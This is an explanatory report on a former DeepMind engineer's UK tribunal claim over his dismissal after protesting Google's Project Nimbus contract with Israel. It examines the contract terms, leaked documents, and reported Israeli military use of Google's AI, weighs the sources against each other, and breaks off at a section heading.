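# Google's Israeli military contracts and its dropped weapons pledge as grievances in the DeepMind dismissal case

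## What did the engineer protest about, and how did he lose his job?

In May 2026 the Guardian reported that a former research engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had taken Google to a UK employment tribunal over the loss of his job. The engineer, who is of Palestinian heritage and has kept his name out of the press, left in the autumn of 2025 after protesting inside the company against its dealings with the Israeli military and a change in its AI rules. He says Google dismissed him because of those protests. Google disputes his account, and no tribunal is known to have ruled on the case.

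He said Google was supplying cloud computing and AI to Israeli forces that were committing genocide in Gaza. He also objected to Google's decision in February 2025 to drop a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

The grievance about the weapons pledge rests on a documented event: Google removed the pledge from its AI Principles, the published rules for its AI work. The grievance about Israeli military contracts mixes fact with allegation. Google acknowledges Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021 under which it and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli state, but denies that the contract is aimed at sensitive military work. Israel rejects the charge of genocide.

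### The laboratory, the campaigners and the court

Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, which Google builds into its own products and sells to outside customers. Another division, Google Cloud, handles much of that selling, and rents computing power, storage and AI tools to businesses and governments. A researcher in London can spend years on a model without meeting any of the customers who use it.

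Project Nimbus is part of Google Cloud's business. After DeepMind staff wrote an earlier letter of protest, a Google spokesperson replied that Nimbus was for workloads "running on our commercial cloud by Israeli government ministries", as Hale reported in *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) described a reshuffle since the engineer's departure that employees think pulls DeepMind closer to Google.

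The fullest public account of what the engineer did is *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, by Foxglove, a group that campaigns for technology workers and is supporting his case. His lawyer is Michael Newman of the law firm Leigh Day, whose work includes discrimination and equal pay, according to the firm's profile page, *Michael Newman*. The engineer and Google disagree about the facts. An employment tribunal, the court that hears disputes between workers and employers, decides both what happened and whether the law allowed it.

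Foxglove supports the engineer, and the press coverage provides less independent confirmation of its statement than the number of articles might suggest. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* follows the statement closely, in places word for word, though the magazine also obtained a reply from Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee* and a similar NDTV article retell the Guardian's report, which drew on the tribunal claim and what the engineer told the newspaper. Nearly everything known about the case therefore comes from the engineer and the people helping him, apart from a few sentences from Google.

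### Posts, emails, a union and a petition

Foxglove says the engineer began by using internal discussion forums and email to question the company's support for military forces involved in genocide. It does not quote or date any of these messages, so it is hard to judge their tone or how long the protest lasted.

The engineer emailed colleagues about Google's 2025 decision to drop its weapons pledge and urged them to consider forming a union, according to IBTimes UK. NDTV reports that he sent the emails after handing out flyers in the London office. He could not have sent them before February 2025, when Google changed its principles.

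The union he had in mind was United Tech and Allied Workers, part of the Communication Workers Union. He was joining a drive already under way. In April 2025, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff had been seeking in recent weeks to join the Communication Workers Union to challenge the sale of Google's AI to defence groups with ties to the Israeli government (*DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links*, 2025). Whether the engineer was one of the 300 is not public. IBTimes UK reported that he saw his support for a union as part of raising awareness inside the company. The tribunal claim also mentions the organising. The drive continued after he lost his job, and UK staff formally asked Google to recognise two unions on 5 May 2026, the same month his case became public.

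Several hundred employees also signed a petition calling on Google to reverse the change to its principles. Foxglove says the engineer "helped organise" it, while Computer Weekly says only that he signed. Both accounts can be true, since organisers usually sign their own petitions. Management would hardly have noticed one name among several hundred, but an organiser is easier to single out. A tribunal looking into why Google acted as it did might therefore want to know whether he helped organise the petition and whether his managers knew.

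This petition is easy to confuse with one from April 2026, in which more than 600 Google employees opposed letting the US Defense Department use the company's AI for classified work. The engineer had been gone for about half a year by then.

### What the flyers claimed and what they asked

The engineer distributed flyers in DeepMind's London offices, and Foxglove also mentions posters. The flyers are the best documented of his actions because the press has quoted two of their lines in full: "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide" and "Is your paycheck worth this?"

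The flyer's eight-word statement can be tested against evidence, but it makes several claims. It says that Google supplies AI to Israeli forces, that this AI is in some sense "military", and that the forces are committing genocide. The second claim is the most ambiguous. "Military AI" may mean a system built for war, such as software that picks targets, or a general-purpose technology sold to many customers, including an army. Someone who reads the flyer in the first sense will look for a custom-built weapon system, whereas a contract and a record of use would be enough to support the second.

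Google's standing reply on Nimbus mainly concerns the first reading. The spokesperson Hale quoted said that Google did not aim the work at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence agencies. That denial is about the kind of work and leaves open whether the military is a customer. Foxglove states flatly that Google provides cloud computing to Israel's Ministry of Defence. The two statements are compatible, and a reader who accepts both could consider the flyer's wording fair or too strong.

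The question about the paycheck assumes that the statement above it is true, and is about whether a salary justifies an employee's share in it. People who agreed on every fact might still answer differently. A researcher on a medical project might think her work too remote from Gaza to make her responsible, or believe she could do more good by staying and arguing. Another might think that anyone who improves the company's AI also improves whatever the company sells. The engineer leaned towards the stricter view. He told the Guardian that a job at a leading AI laboratory had once been "a childhood dream", but that as Google made more deals he came to feel, going in each day, that he was "betraying humanity and your people".

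The question on the flyers was also more personal than a petition to the company, because it was addressed to colleagues at their place of work and concerned their own pay. That may help explain why the flyers feature so prominently in accounts of his departure, although Google has not said publicly that it objected to their wording.

Since leaving, he has put the charge more strongly. "Google fired me for stating the obvious", he told Foxglove, adding that "our work on AI was sold to facilitate genocide". The flyer was about what Google provides, but here he also refers to DeepMind's own research ("our work") and, on the natural reading, to the purpose of the sale. Evidence that Israeli forces used Google's cloud storage would support part of the flyer, but it would not show that they used anything made at DeepMind or that Google sold such work to facilitate genocide.

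### Meetings, then a dismissal or a resignation

By the engineer's account, Google first responded to the petition and the other activities by inviting him to meetings with HR staff. According to Foxglove, he came away with "the strong impression" that Google actively discouraged criticism of the change to the AI Principles and any communication linking Google UK to the war in Gaza, which covered both of his grievances.

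Other accounts of this episode differ slightly. Computer Weekly reports a single meeting and says HR discouraged him, without saying that this was his impression. NDTV reports meetings "with a manager". The missing qualifier matters more than the number of meetings, because an impression falls short of an order. If HR explicitly told him to stop and he carried on, Google could argue that it acted because he refused an instruction, not because of his opinions. If HR only hinted, that argument is weaker, and his complaint that the company was trying to quieten him is harder to check without notes or witnesses.

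He did carry on. He gave out more flyers and posters, and after that, Foxglove says, Google dismissed him.

According to IBTimes UK and NDTV, both drawing on the Guardian's reporting, Google says it did not dismiss the engineer but concluded that he had resigned, which he denies. Neither outlet reported what Google treated as a resignation, whether a letter, a remark in a meeting or a failure to turn up. The two sides disagree most about whether he was dismissed, and the question is basic in law because an unfair dismissal claim requires a dismissal.

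The sources also disagree about the date. Foxglove puts the dismissal in October 2025, while Computer Weekly puts it in September, as do IBTimes UK and NDTV, following the Guardian. Both dates could be right if the decision was made in September and took effect in October, but nobody has confirmed this. The date matters because the deadline for bringing an unfair dismissal claim runs from the day the employment ends.

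### Google's answer

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the engineer's account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that Google would not comment further for the time being. The spokesperson did not say which facts were wrong, so Google may be disputing the resignation, the content of the meetings, the reason for his departure or the description of its work for Israel.

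Google also gave a general assurance that it would not terminate an employee for sharing opinions or engaging in constructive debate in line with company policies. The assurance covers only speech that those policies allow, and Google has not said whether it thinks the engineer's flyers, posts or emails broke a rule, so an outsider can learn little from it about his case.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at the same laboratory who resigned in October 2026, gave one example of how those policies worked at the time. She returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and began posting news articles about Project Nimbus in internal channels. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that posts containing the word "genocide" were deleted under a rule against "aggressive language". This is one employee's recollection, and it concerns her posts,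 not his. If it is accurate, then within weeks of his departure Google was deleting staff posts that contained the central word of his flyer.

### The claim and its present state

The engineer has brought claims for unfair dismissal, discrimination based on belief, and whistleblowing detriment, which is harm an employer does to a worker for reporting wrongdoing.

The whistleblowing and discrimination claims rest on different ideas. For the whistleblowing claim, Foxglove says, he argues that he was alerting colleagues and management to a breach of the duty under international law to prevent genocide. That ties the claim closely to the supply of Israeli forces. The dropped pledge fits less obviously, since it was a policy Google had set for itself. For the discrimination claim, he relies on a belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. A person can hold that belief whatever a court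 decides about genocide in Gaza, and it could underlie both of his grievances.

His supporters say Google retaliated against him. Rosa Curling, Foxglove's co-executive director, says the company sacked him for an act of internal whistleblowing when it should have listened to his warnings. Newman, his lawyer, expects the case to be important in showing what protection employees have when they speak out about armies using their employer's products. Both speak for one side of an ongoing dispute, and the tribunal will have to examine evidence that neither side has published, starting with what the engineer and HR said to each other.

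When IBTimes UK covered the claim in May 2026, Google had given no detailed public response and the tribunal had made no findings. As of early December 2026, there are no press reports of a hearing, a ruling or a settlement. The case may still have progressed, because the press can easily miss a short preliminary hearing and parties often keep settlements confidential.

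## What has Google agreed to supply to the Israeli state and its military?

Whether Google provides "military AI", the charge on the engineer's flyer, depends first on what it has agreed to sell. The main agreement is Project Nimbus. Much of the contract is secret, and what outsiders know of it comes from Israeli procurement documents, papers leaked from Google and Israel's Finance Ministry, and a few short statements by the companies.

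### The tender, the data centres and the money

A cloud customer's files and programs are on machines in someone else's data centres. The location of those machines matters to a government because a foreign court may be able to demand the data on them.

In April 2021, Israel's Finance Ministry announced that Google and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, had won the Nimbus tender against Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, NDTV reported. The winners were to set up data centres in Israel and keep the data in the country under strict security guidelines. The ministry planned four phases: building the infrastructure, writing a government policy for moving to the cloud, moving the systems, and then controlling and optimising how offices used the cloud.

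The Israeli government signed with Google and Amazon in May 2021, and the military was a customer from the start. Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021), based on a Reuters report, described the deal as serving the public sector and the military. The Finance Ministry's announcement that year named "the defense establishment" among the users.

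The usual figure of $1.2 billion covers both companies, and neither has published its share. Google forecast $1.26 billion in revenue over seven years, according to internal documents described in Deccan Herald's *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a reprint of a December 2024 New York Times report. It expected $525 million of that from the Ministry of Defense, $208 million from the rest of central government, and further revenue from local governments and some health care providers.

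On those numbers, the Ministry of Defense would account for about 42 percent of Google's revenue from the deal and about 72 percent of central government spending under it. Google therefore expected the ministry to be its largest single customer under the contract. These figures are forecasts, and Google has not disclosed what the ministry has actually spent.

### What is in the catalogue

Google supplies storage, tools for analysing large amounts of data, videoconferencing, and the processing power to run applications and AI, according to the New York Times report in Deccan Herald. It also supplies technology that detects objects in images and video. The Intercept, an American investigative news site, reported in 2022 that Google had made its full suite of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the Ministry of Defense.

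Some of these tools are ready to use, so a customer can send in a picture and get back a list of what is in it. Others let customers train their own AI models to recognise whatever is shown in the examples they supply. A roads department could use this general-purpose technology to find potholes, and an army could use it to find vehicles from the air, without Google having to know about either. Object detection has more obvious military uses than videoconferencing, though nothing in the catalogue is a weapon.

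Google also hosts a "digital marketplace" for the Israeli government, similar to an app store for other companies' software. According to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024), it offers Foundry, a data analysis tool from the US defence contractor Palantir. Palantir markets Foundry mainly as civilian software, though US Special Operations Command and Britain's Royal Navy use it. Its listing does not mean that any Israeli office has bought it.

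The 2021 contract predates Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Google has since added Gemini to its general cloud business, but the published Nimbus documents do not show whether Israeli customers can buy it, or anything else from DeepMind, under this contract.

### Which bodies may buy, and which must

A 63-page Israeli procurement document sets out how state bodies obtain Nimbus services. One appendix lists bodies that are "required to purchase" them from the winning bidders. These bodies do not have to use cloud services, but any that want them must buy from Google or Amazon unless two government committees grant an exemption.

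| Body | Main work | What reporters have established about its place in Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defense and IDF | Defence | Both are customers; training materials from 2022 confirmed that the ministry would use Google Cloud |
| Shin Bet (Israeli Security Agency) | Domestic security and intelligence | Google's internal papers provide for unclassified work |
| Israel Aerospace Industries and its subsidiary Elta | Drones, other weapons and surveillance equipment | On the list of obligatory customers |
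| Rafael Advanced Defense Systems | Missiles and the Iron Dome rocket-defence system | On the list; said in June 2023 that it had begun moving some "unclassified" work to Amazon |
| Bank of Israel and Israel Airports Authority | Civilian services | On the list |
| Settlement Division | Expanding Israeli settlements in the West Bank | On the list |
| Israel Land Authority | Allocating land, including in the occupied West Bank | A confirmed customer |

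The state-owned arms makers are the most striking names on the list, but it does not show what they buy or whether they buy it from Google or Amazon. The Intercept could not establish either point in 2024, and Rafael's announcement concerned Amazon. A year later, The Intercept reported that Google sells cloud services to Israel Aerospace Industries through Nimbus, but did not describe them. The public documents do not show whether a weapons company uses Google's cloud to design missiles or to run its payroll.

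### The "adjusted" terms of service

Google has told reporters and its own staff that Israeli customers must follow Google Cloud's standard terms of service and its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do. The terms forbid, among other things, violating people's legal rights and any use that can cause death or serious harm. If they applied to the IDF in the ordinary way, they would substantially limit how it could use Google Cloud in war.

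The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a clause in the procurement document under which only a separate set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" governs the cloud services. The Israeli government had altered the two suppliers' agreements for each service in the contract and kept the right to "make any use of any service" in a supplier's catalogue. The rules for the digital marketplace go further and exclude all restrictions, including rules on permitted use.

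The adjusted terms are not public, and a Finance Ministry spokesperson declined to share them because they are "confidential". They may keep many of Google's usual prohibitions, or even keep all of them and change only things like liability. But because separate terms govern the contract, Google's links to the public version are weak evidence of what Israel has accepted.

When The Intercept asked about the adjusted terms, Google spokesperson Atle Erlingsson declined to discuss the contract language. He said Google had been very clear about the terms and policy that govern Nimbus, and that "nothing has changed". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had given staff the same assurance that October. When asked how Google made sure Nimbus was consistent with its AI Principles, he said everything on its public cloud was subject to the acceptable use policy and terms of service.

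Two later leaks make that assurance look weaker. One is an internal report that Google staff wrote after the company won the bid, which The Intercept described in May 2025 in *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal*. The staff saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would break the acceptable use policy, because the government "should not be posting harmful content itself". They were evidently thinking of viruses and illegal images, not military operations. They also noted that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the way most advantageous to the customer.

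The other leak was of Israeli Finance Ministry papers, including a finalised version of the contract. The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported on them in October 2025. By the ministry's analysis, Israel may use any service it likes as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. According to a government memo written some months after the signing, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms of service to the contract.

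### Whether Google could cut off a customer

The leaked papers conflict on whether Google can suspend Israeli customers who break its rules. According to Google's documents, as the New York Times described them in Deccan Herald, Israel gave the company the right to suspend customers who violated its terms of service and acceptable use policy. According to the Finance Ministry papers, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms or the companies later change their policies. A company that imposed such restrictions would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

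The officials who drafted the contract wanted to prevent the companies from deciding "that a certain customer is causing them damage" and ending sales to that state body, The Wire reported. They were worried about pressure from the companies' staff, among other things. Soon after the award, reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether the companies could ever end the service, and he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

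Both sets of papers may be accurate. The right to suspend might cover only narrow breaches, such as spreading a computer virus, or it might come from an earlier stage of the negotiations and have been superseded by the final contract. A finalised contract is better evidence than a company's summary of its position, but the press has published only extracts of the contract.

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off the Israeli military's access to some of its products after the same three outlets reported that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft sells to Israel under contracts separate from Nimbus. If the leaked Nimbus terms are genuine, Google could not do the same without risking a lawsuit and penalties, even if its staff or its AI Principles demanded it.

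Google would not tell the reporters which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Its spokesperson repeated that nothing had changed and called the story "yet another attempt to falsely imply otherwise". Amazon said that it does not discuss customers without their consent and has no "visibility into their workloads" (the programs and data they run on its cloud). The Finance Ministry refused to disclose commercial terms but confirmed that both companies are under "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

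### Up to 23 years

Nimbus runs for an initial seven years, so the first term should end in 2028. According to Google's second internal report, Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, leaving Google "limited ability" to get out. If the 23 years count from the signing, Google could be supplying the Israeli state until 2044.

The option matters because a company is normally free to leave when a contract expires. Even if a future Google management agreed with the engineer, it might be unable to refuse an extension or, if the Finance Ministry papers are accurate, to choose which state bodies it serves. The Intercept sent Google detailed questions about its control over Nimbus. Spokesperson Denise Duffy-Parkes answered none of them and sent a copy of the company's statement from the year before.

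### The coded signal

One unusual reported term concerns foreign demands for Israel's data. American law can compel a US company to hand over data it stores abroad, and the court or agency demanding it often forbids the company to tell the customer. Israeli officials foresaw such demands, for example in an investigation of human rights abuses against Palestinians, and wanted to be warned even if a gag order prohibited it.

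According to the October 2025 reports, the contract requires the company to pay the Israeli government within 24 hours of handing over the data, to signal which country obtained it. The amount in shekels is that country's dialling code, followed by zeros to make four digits. The company would pay 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the gag order bars the company from even hinting at the country, it pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000). The contract's term for these payments is "special compensation", and the arrangement has become known as the "winking mechanism".

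Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with US law, forcing the companies to break either the contract or the law. A former US government lawyer told the Guardian that the scheme seemed "awfully cute" and that a court would probably have little sympathy for it. Other experts thought it might comply with the letter of the law.

Google's spokesperson said it was "false" to imply that the company had been involved in illegal activity and "categorically wrong" to suggest that it evades legal obligations in any country. The statement did not address whether the clause exists. Amazon came closer to denying the practice, saying it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. The Finance Ministry called the insinuation that it compels companies to break the law "baseless". Neither company would say whether it had ever sent a signal, so the clause may have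 gone unused since 2021.

The Jerusalem Post also covered the mechanism, but it relied on the same leaked papers, so its article does not independently confirm it. Google's internal reports are a better check because they reached the press months earlier and by another route. They do not mention coded payments, but according to them Google must tell Israel of foreign investigations as early as possible, must "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" foreign governments' requests for access, and in some cases needs Israeli approval before it answers law enforcement. Google's staff warned that this "could cause us to breach international legal orders".

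The clause is only indirectly relevant to the engineer's grievance. It would make it harder for a foreign court to find out, without Israel's knowledge, whether the IDF uses Google's AI, but it doesn't affect whether the IDF does so.

### What Google knew before it signed

On 10 December 2020 Edward du Boulay, a Google lawyer, wrote to executives about the coming bid for what he believed was the largest government purchase of public cloud services in the world. He warned that Google would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", The Intercept reported. He added that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages over breaches.

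In January 2021, four months before the signing, lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants made a fuller assessment of what might happen with "sensitive customers" such as the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency. They warned that Google's services "could be used for, or linked to, the facilitation of human rights violations", and named Israeli activity in the West Bank as an example. They also worried about the company's reputation.

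According to the assessment, Google would have trouble detecting abuse because it would get only "very limited visibility" into how customers used its software. It also could not restrict the kinds of services and information that the defence ministry or the security agency moved to the cloud. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the contract personally, in full knowledge of these risks, before the company submitted its proposal.

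Google had hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, to vet the deal. BSR made three recommendations, which the New York Times set out in its report for Deccan Herald's readers and others:

- Google should not let Israel's military and other sensitive customers buy or use its AI and machine learning tools.
- It should carry out due diligence to make sure that customers used the services as intended.
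- It should write its AI Principles into the contract, which would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance or to harm people.

Google had withheld AI from sensitive customers in other countries but did not do so in Israel. The Israeli government did not add the AI Principles to the contract, and Google instead obtained the disputed right to suspend. The due diligence BSR wanted would have been difficult for a supplier that knew so little about its customers.

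The first of these recommendations comes closest to the engineer's own objection. Before the deal existed, a consultancy hired by Google had advised it not to supply AI to the Israeli military. Google's own advisers had therefore taken the same concern seriously, though that does not prove that the feared harm occurred. A Google spokesperson told the New York Times that the company has "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which includes compliance with its AI Principles.

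Three experts in international law told The Intercept that the awareness of risks shown in the documents might expose Google to liability. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague said a court would ask whether Google knew, or should have known, that its software was helping to commit atrocities. There is almost no precedent for holding a software company responsible for what an army does with its products, and such a case would require proof of more than awareness.

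The papers can prove only so much, because Google's staff wrote them more than two years before the Gaza war began in October 2023 and used the West Bank as their example. The staff foresaw a risk of human rights violations, and the company went ahead. The engineer has since said that Google sold its AI work "to facilitate genocide", but nothing in the papers points to that purpose. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights argues that Google's conduct in later years matters too, because a company has to respond as the risk of misuse grows.

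### What Google's statement denies

Google's answer to questions about Nimbus has hardly changed since 2024. The company says the contract is commercial cloud work for government ministries that accept its terms, and that the work is not "directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons ...".

"Directed at" describes a contract's intended purpose and leaves open how the product is actually used. A supplier can truthfully deny directing a product at the army even if the army is free to buy it and use it as it pleases. Under the reported terms, Google would have little means of checking that use.

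The words "relevant to weapons or intelligence services" narrow the denial further, so it doesn't cover other military work, such as an army's payroll, medical records or supply orders. The phrase could apply to the whole list, which would mean Google is denying only highly sensitive, classified or military work connected to weapons or intelligence. It could also apply only to "military workloads", which would mean Google is also denying all highly sensitive or classified work.

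The leaked papers give some support to the word "classified" in the statement about Nimbus. Google's internal reports describe Nimbus as covering unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, while a second contract, code-named "Natrolite", would handle classified work. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked whether it had any part in Natrolite. If it has, the statement would still be true of Nimbus but badly misleading as a description of all Google's work for Israel.

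Google planned to handle some classified information under Nimbus. The internal reports describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the state that they could not share with the rest of the company. The team would train with government security agencies and hold joint drills "tailored to specific threats." This suggests that its job is to protect the cloud from attack, so the team's existence does not show that Nimbus carries classified workloads. But Google's staff noted that the company offered no other country such an arrangement, which makes Nimbus look less like an ordinary commercial service.

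Other parts of the statement are harder to defend. Shin Bet is an intelligence service, and Google's own documents show that the company expected it to use Nimbus. Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries are companies, not ministries. The sentence about terms of service omits the adjusted version. When The Intercept asked in 2024 how work with arms makers could fit the statement, Google spokesperson Anna Kowalczyk repeated the statement and declined to answer specific questions.

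Kowalczyk also said then that Google would not design or deploy AI as weapons or for mass surveillance. Google dropped the pledge behind that statement in February 2025. In its replies about Nimbus in May and October of that year, the company relied on the contract's purpose and on the terms of service and acceptable use policy, and both times maintained that nothing had changed.

### The contract in 2026

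Nimbus appears to be running as before. Its first term has about two years left, and 2026 press coverage mentions no renewal, rewriting or cancellation, and no lawsuit to end it. Because the adjusted terms are secret and Israel can change the contract on its own, an amendment could easily go unnoticed.

Pressure on Google has come mainly from outside the courts. In 2025 the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, recommended that shareholders reject a proposal for an independent audit of whether customers' military and surveillance uses of its products contribute to human rights harms. The proposal cited Nimbus. The board said existing oversight was enough and pointed to the AI Principles, which by then no longer contained the weapons pledge. In June 2026 Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026) reported that many students at an American graduation ceremony had walked out on Google's chief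 executive, Sundar Pichai, over the company's work with the Israeli government. Google staff have protested against the Nimbus contract for years.

The Israeli government is buying more AI. Nati Cohen, head of the national digital agency, told a Google Cloud conference in Israel in October 2026 that about 25,000 government employees already used AI at work and that all government employees would by the end of 2027, according to *עד סוף 2027, כל עובדי הממשלה יהיו משתמשי AI* (הטוני, 2026). The venue suggests that Google hopes to supply some of this AI, but does not show that Google has been chosen to do so.

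Some evidence about Israel's cloud also concerns only one of the two suppliers. In November 2026 the Guardian published documents on the Israeli army's transfer of 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud service to track Palestinians by facial recognition, as Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) reported.

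## What is known about the Israeli military's use of Google's AI?

The engineer's flyer claimed that Google "provides military AI". A contract alone doesn't show whether it does, because an army may never use a service it has the right to buy. Requests for more of the service, office use and use in deciding what to bomb each need separate evidence. Reporters have documented the Israeli military's access to Google's AI and several requests for more of it. They have also described one case of use in some detail, a July 2024 support request about aerial video. No published evidence links Google's AI to a particular strike, raid or arrest.

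### What access amounts to

The Ministry of Defense and the IDF are Nimbus customers, but this reveals little about how they use the services. In October 2023, the month the Gaza war began, Google Cloud (2023) wrote a document in Hebrew for Israeli ministries about Nimbus services that could help them in an emergency. These included backups, with copies held in other data centres in Israel, and a tool that checks a customer's cloud systems for security weaknesses. A defence ministry could use both throughout a war without using Google's AI in the fighting.

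### Requests for more AI after 7 October

Israel's Defense Ministry was asking Google for more AI within weeks of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023, according to internal documents from Google's cloud division. The Washington Post described the documents in January 2025 in *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel’s military after Hamas attack*.

The ministry urgently wanted to expand its use of Vertex, a Google service that lets customers apply AI algorithms to their own data. Cloud companies commonly cap each customer's use of AI services, so customers have to ask for more. A Google Cloud employee escalated the ministry's requests within the company. In one document, the employee warned that the military would turn to Amazon if Google didn't provide more access quickly. In mid-November, the employee thanked a co-worker for helping with the ministry's request.

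The Post concluded that Google had fulfilled requests from the military. The documents suggest that the ministry was already using Vertex, since it wanted to "expand" that use. They also suggest that Google did more than offer a self-service product, because at least one employee knew who the customer was and that a war had started, and pressed colleagues to say yes.

The warning about Amazon contains a common argument for such sales, which is that the army would have bought much the same thing elsewhere. If that is right, a refusal by Google might have changed little in Gaza. But the flyer was about what Google provides, which this argument doesn't affect.

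Google employees again asked for more AI access for the IDF in the spring and summer of 2024. In late November 2024, an employee requested access to Gemini for the IDF, which wanted to build its own AI assistant to process documents and audio. This request probably matters most to the engineer because Google DeepMind develops Gemini, whereas a DeepMind researcher could have regarded Vertex, a Google Cloud service, as another division's business.

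The documents do not show what the military did with Google's AI. An assistant that processes documents and audio could summarise either supply orders or intercepted phone calls. The Washington Post noted that armies can use the same AI to automate office tasks far from the front. Google, Amazon and the IDF declined to comment.

### What Israeli officials have said

Israeli officials have said more than Google about the cloud's part in the war. Critics of Nimbus most often quote a remark by Gaby Portnoy, then director general of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, the government's cyber defence agency. He told a conference in early 2024 that thanks to the Nimbus public cloud, "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting". He said these things played "a significant part in the victory" and added, "I will not elaborate."

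People and Computers, the Israeli media outlet that hosted the conference, published the remark, and the Post quoted it about a year later. Portnoy was plainly talking about combat, which is awkward for Google because its standing statement plays down military work under Nimbus. But he credited the Nimbus cloud as a whole, which Google and Amazon both supply, and he did not mention AI. He also ran a cyber defence agency, not an army unit, and an official speaking at an industry event might be expected to praise a big government project.

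The commander of the Israeli army's Center of Computing and Information Systems, which processes data for the military, confirmed in a speech to soldiers and industry staff that the army had been using cloud storage and AI services from civilian technology companies. The logos of Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure appeared in the presentation, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. The speech is good evidence that the army uses commercial AI, but weaker evidence that it uses Google's, because Google's logo could also have appeared if the army only stored files with Google and bought its AI from another company.

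A senior IDF official also told the Post in the summer of 2024 that the military had invested heavily in cloud technology, often with US companies, and had tested generative AI from several firms. One use was to scan audio, video and text from the IDF's own systems for an audit of its operations before the 7 October attack. Such an audit is a military use of AI, but few of the engineer's colleagues would have thought of it when they read "military AI".

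### The support request about aerial video

The Washington Post published the most detailed evidence of use on 1 February 2026, several months after the engineer had left, in *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges*. The evidence comes from internal Google documents that a former employee attached to a confidential complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. The former employee is anonymous and is not known to be the engineer.

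In July 2024 Google Cloud received a customer support request from someone with an IDF email address. The name on it matched that of a publicly listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint alleges is an IDF contractor. CloudEx helped sponsor a 2024 conference, "IT for IDF", where Israeli military officials said cloud computing was important to their operations in Gaza. The sponsorship shows only that CloudEx was interested in military customers. The email address is better evidence that the sender was working for the IDF, because outsiders do not normally have one.

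The sender reported a bug that sometimes made Gemini fail when it analysed aerial footage, and asked for help making it more reliable at identifying objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers. A second Google employee, who according to the complaint worked on the IDF's Google Cloud account, received a copy.

Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the sender told them that the problem had resolved itself.

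If the documents are genuine, someone with an IDF address was already running Gemini, a DeepMind model, on aerial video, and had done so often enough to notice an intermittent fault. The task has an obvious military application. Google's staff could see the address and the list of objects, and they tried to help, but their help may have made no difference because the fault seems to have gone away by itself.

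It is unclear why a Google employee needed to request Gemini access for the IDF in November 2024 if a person with an IDF address was already using it that July. The army may have had several accounts with different permissions, or it may have wanted a newer version. CloudEx may also have been testing the model before the army adopted it. CloudEx and the IDF did not respond to the Post's questions.

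### What the complaint alleges and what it leaves unproved

The former employee's complaint, filed in August 2025, alleges that the contractor's use of Gemini contradicted Google's AI Principles on weapons and surveillance, which still contained the 2018 pledge at the time of the request. Google had also included those policies in its federal filings. The former employee argues that Google misled investors and regulators by acting against them, and so broke securities law.

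In response to the complaint, the SEC could decide that Google misled investors without deciding whether the software harmed anyone. Anyone can file such a complaint with the SEC, which does not publish complaints and need not investigate them. An SEC spokesperson declined to comment.

The former employee told the Post that Google's AI ethics review had been "robust" on many of their own projects, but that with Israel and Gaza "the opposite was true".

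The complaint claims that the use of Gemini was connected to Israel's operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence. The date makes the link plausible, since Israeli forces were fighting in Gaza in July 2024, but they were also exchanging fire with Hezbollah across the Lebanese border. The objects on the list don't establish a link to Gaza either. Hamas has few if any armoured vehicles, so a user looking for them may have had another front in mind or wanted to track Israel's own units. The footage could equally have come from an exercise or a sales demonstration.

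The published account does not mention anyone acting on what Gemini identified. To connect the request to harm in Gaza, an investigator would need to know where the footage came from, who saw the results and what they did next. CloudEx and the IDF could answer those questions, and Google might be able to answer some.

### Is a couple of hundred dollars too little to matter?

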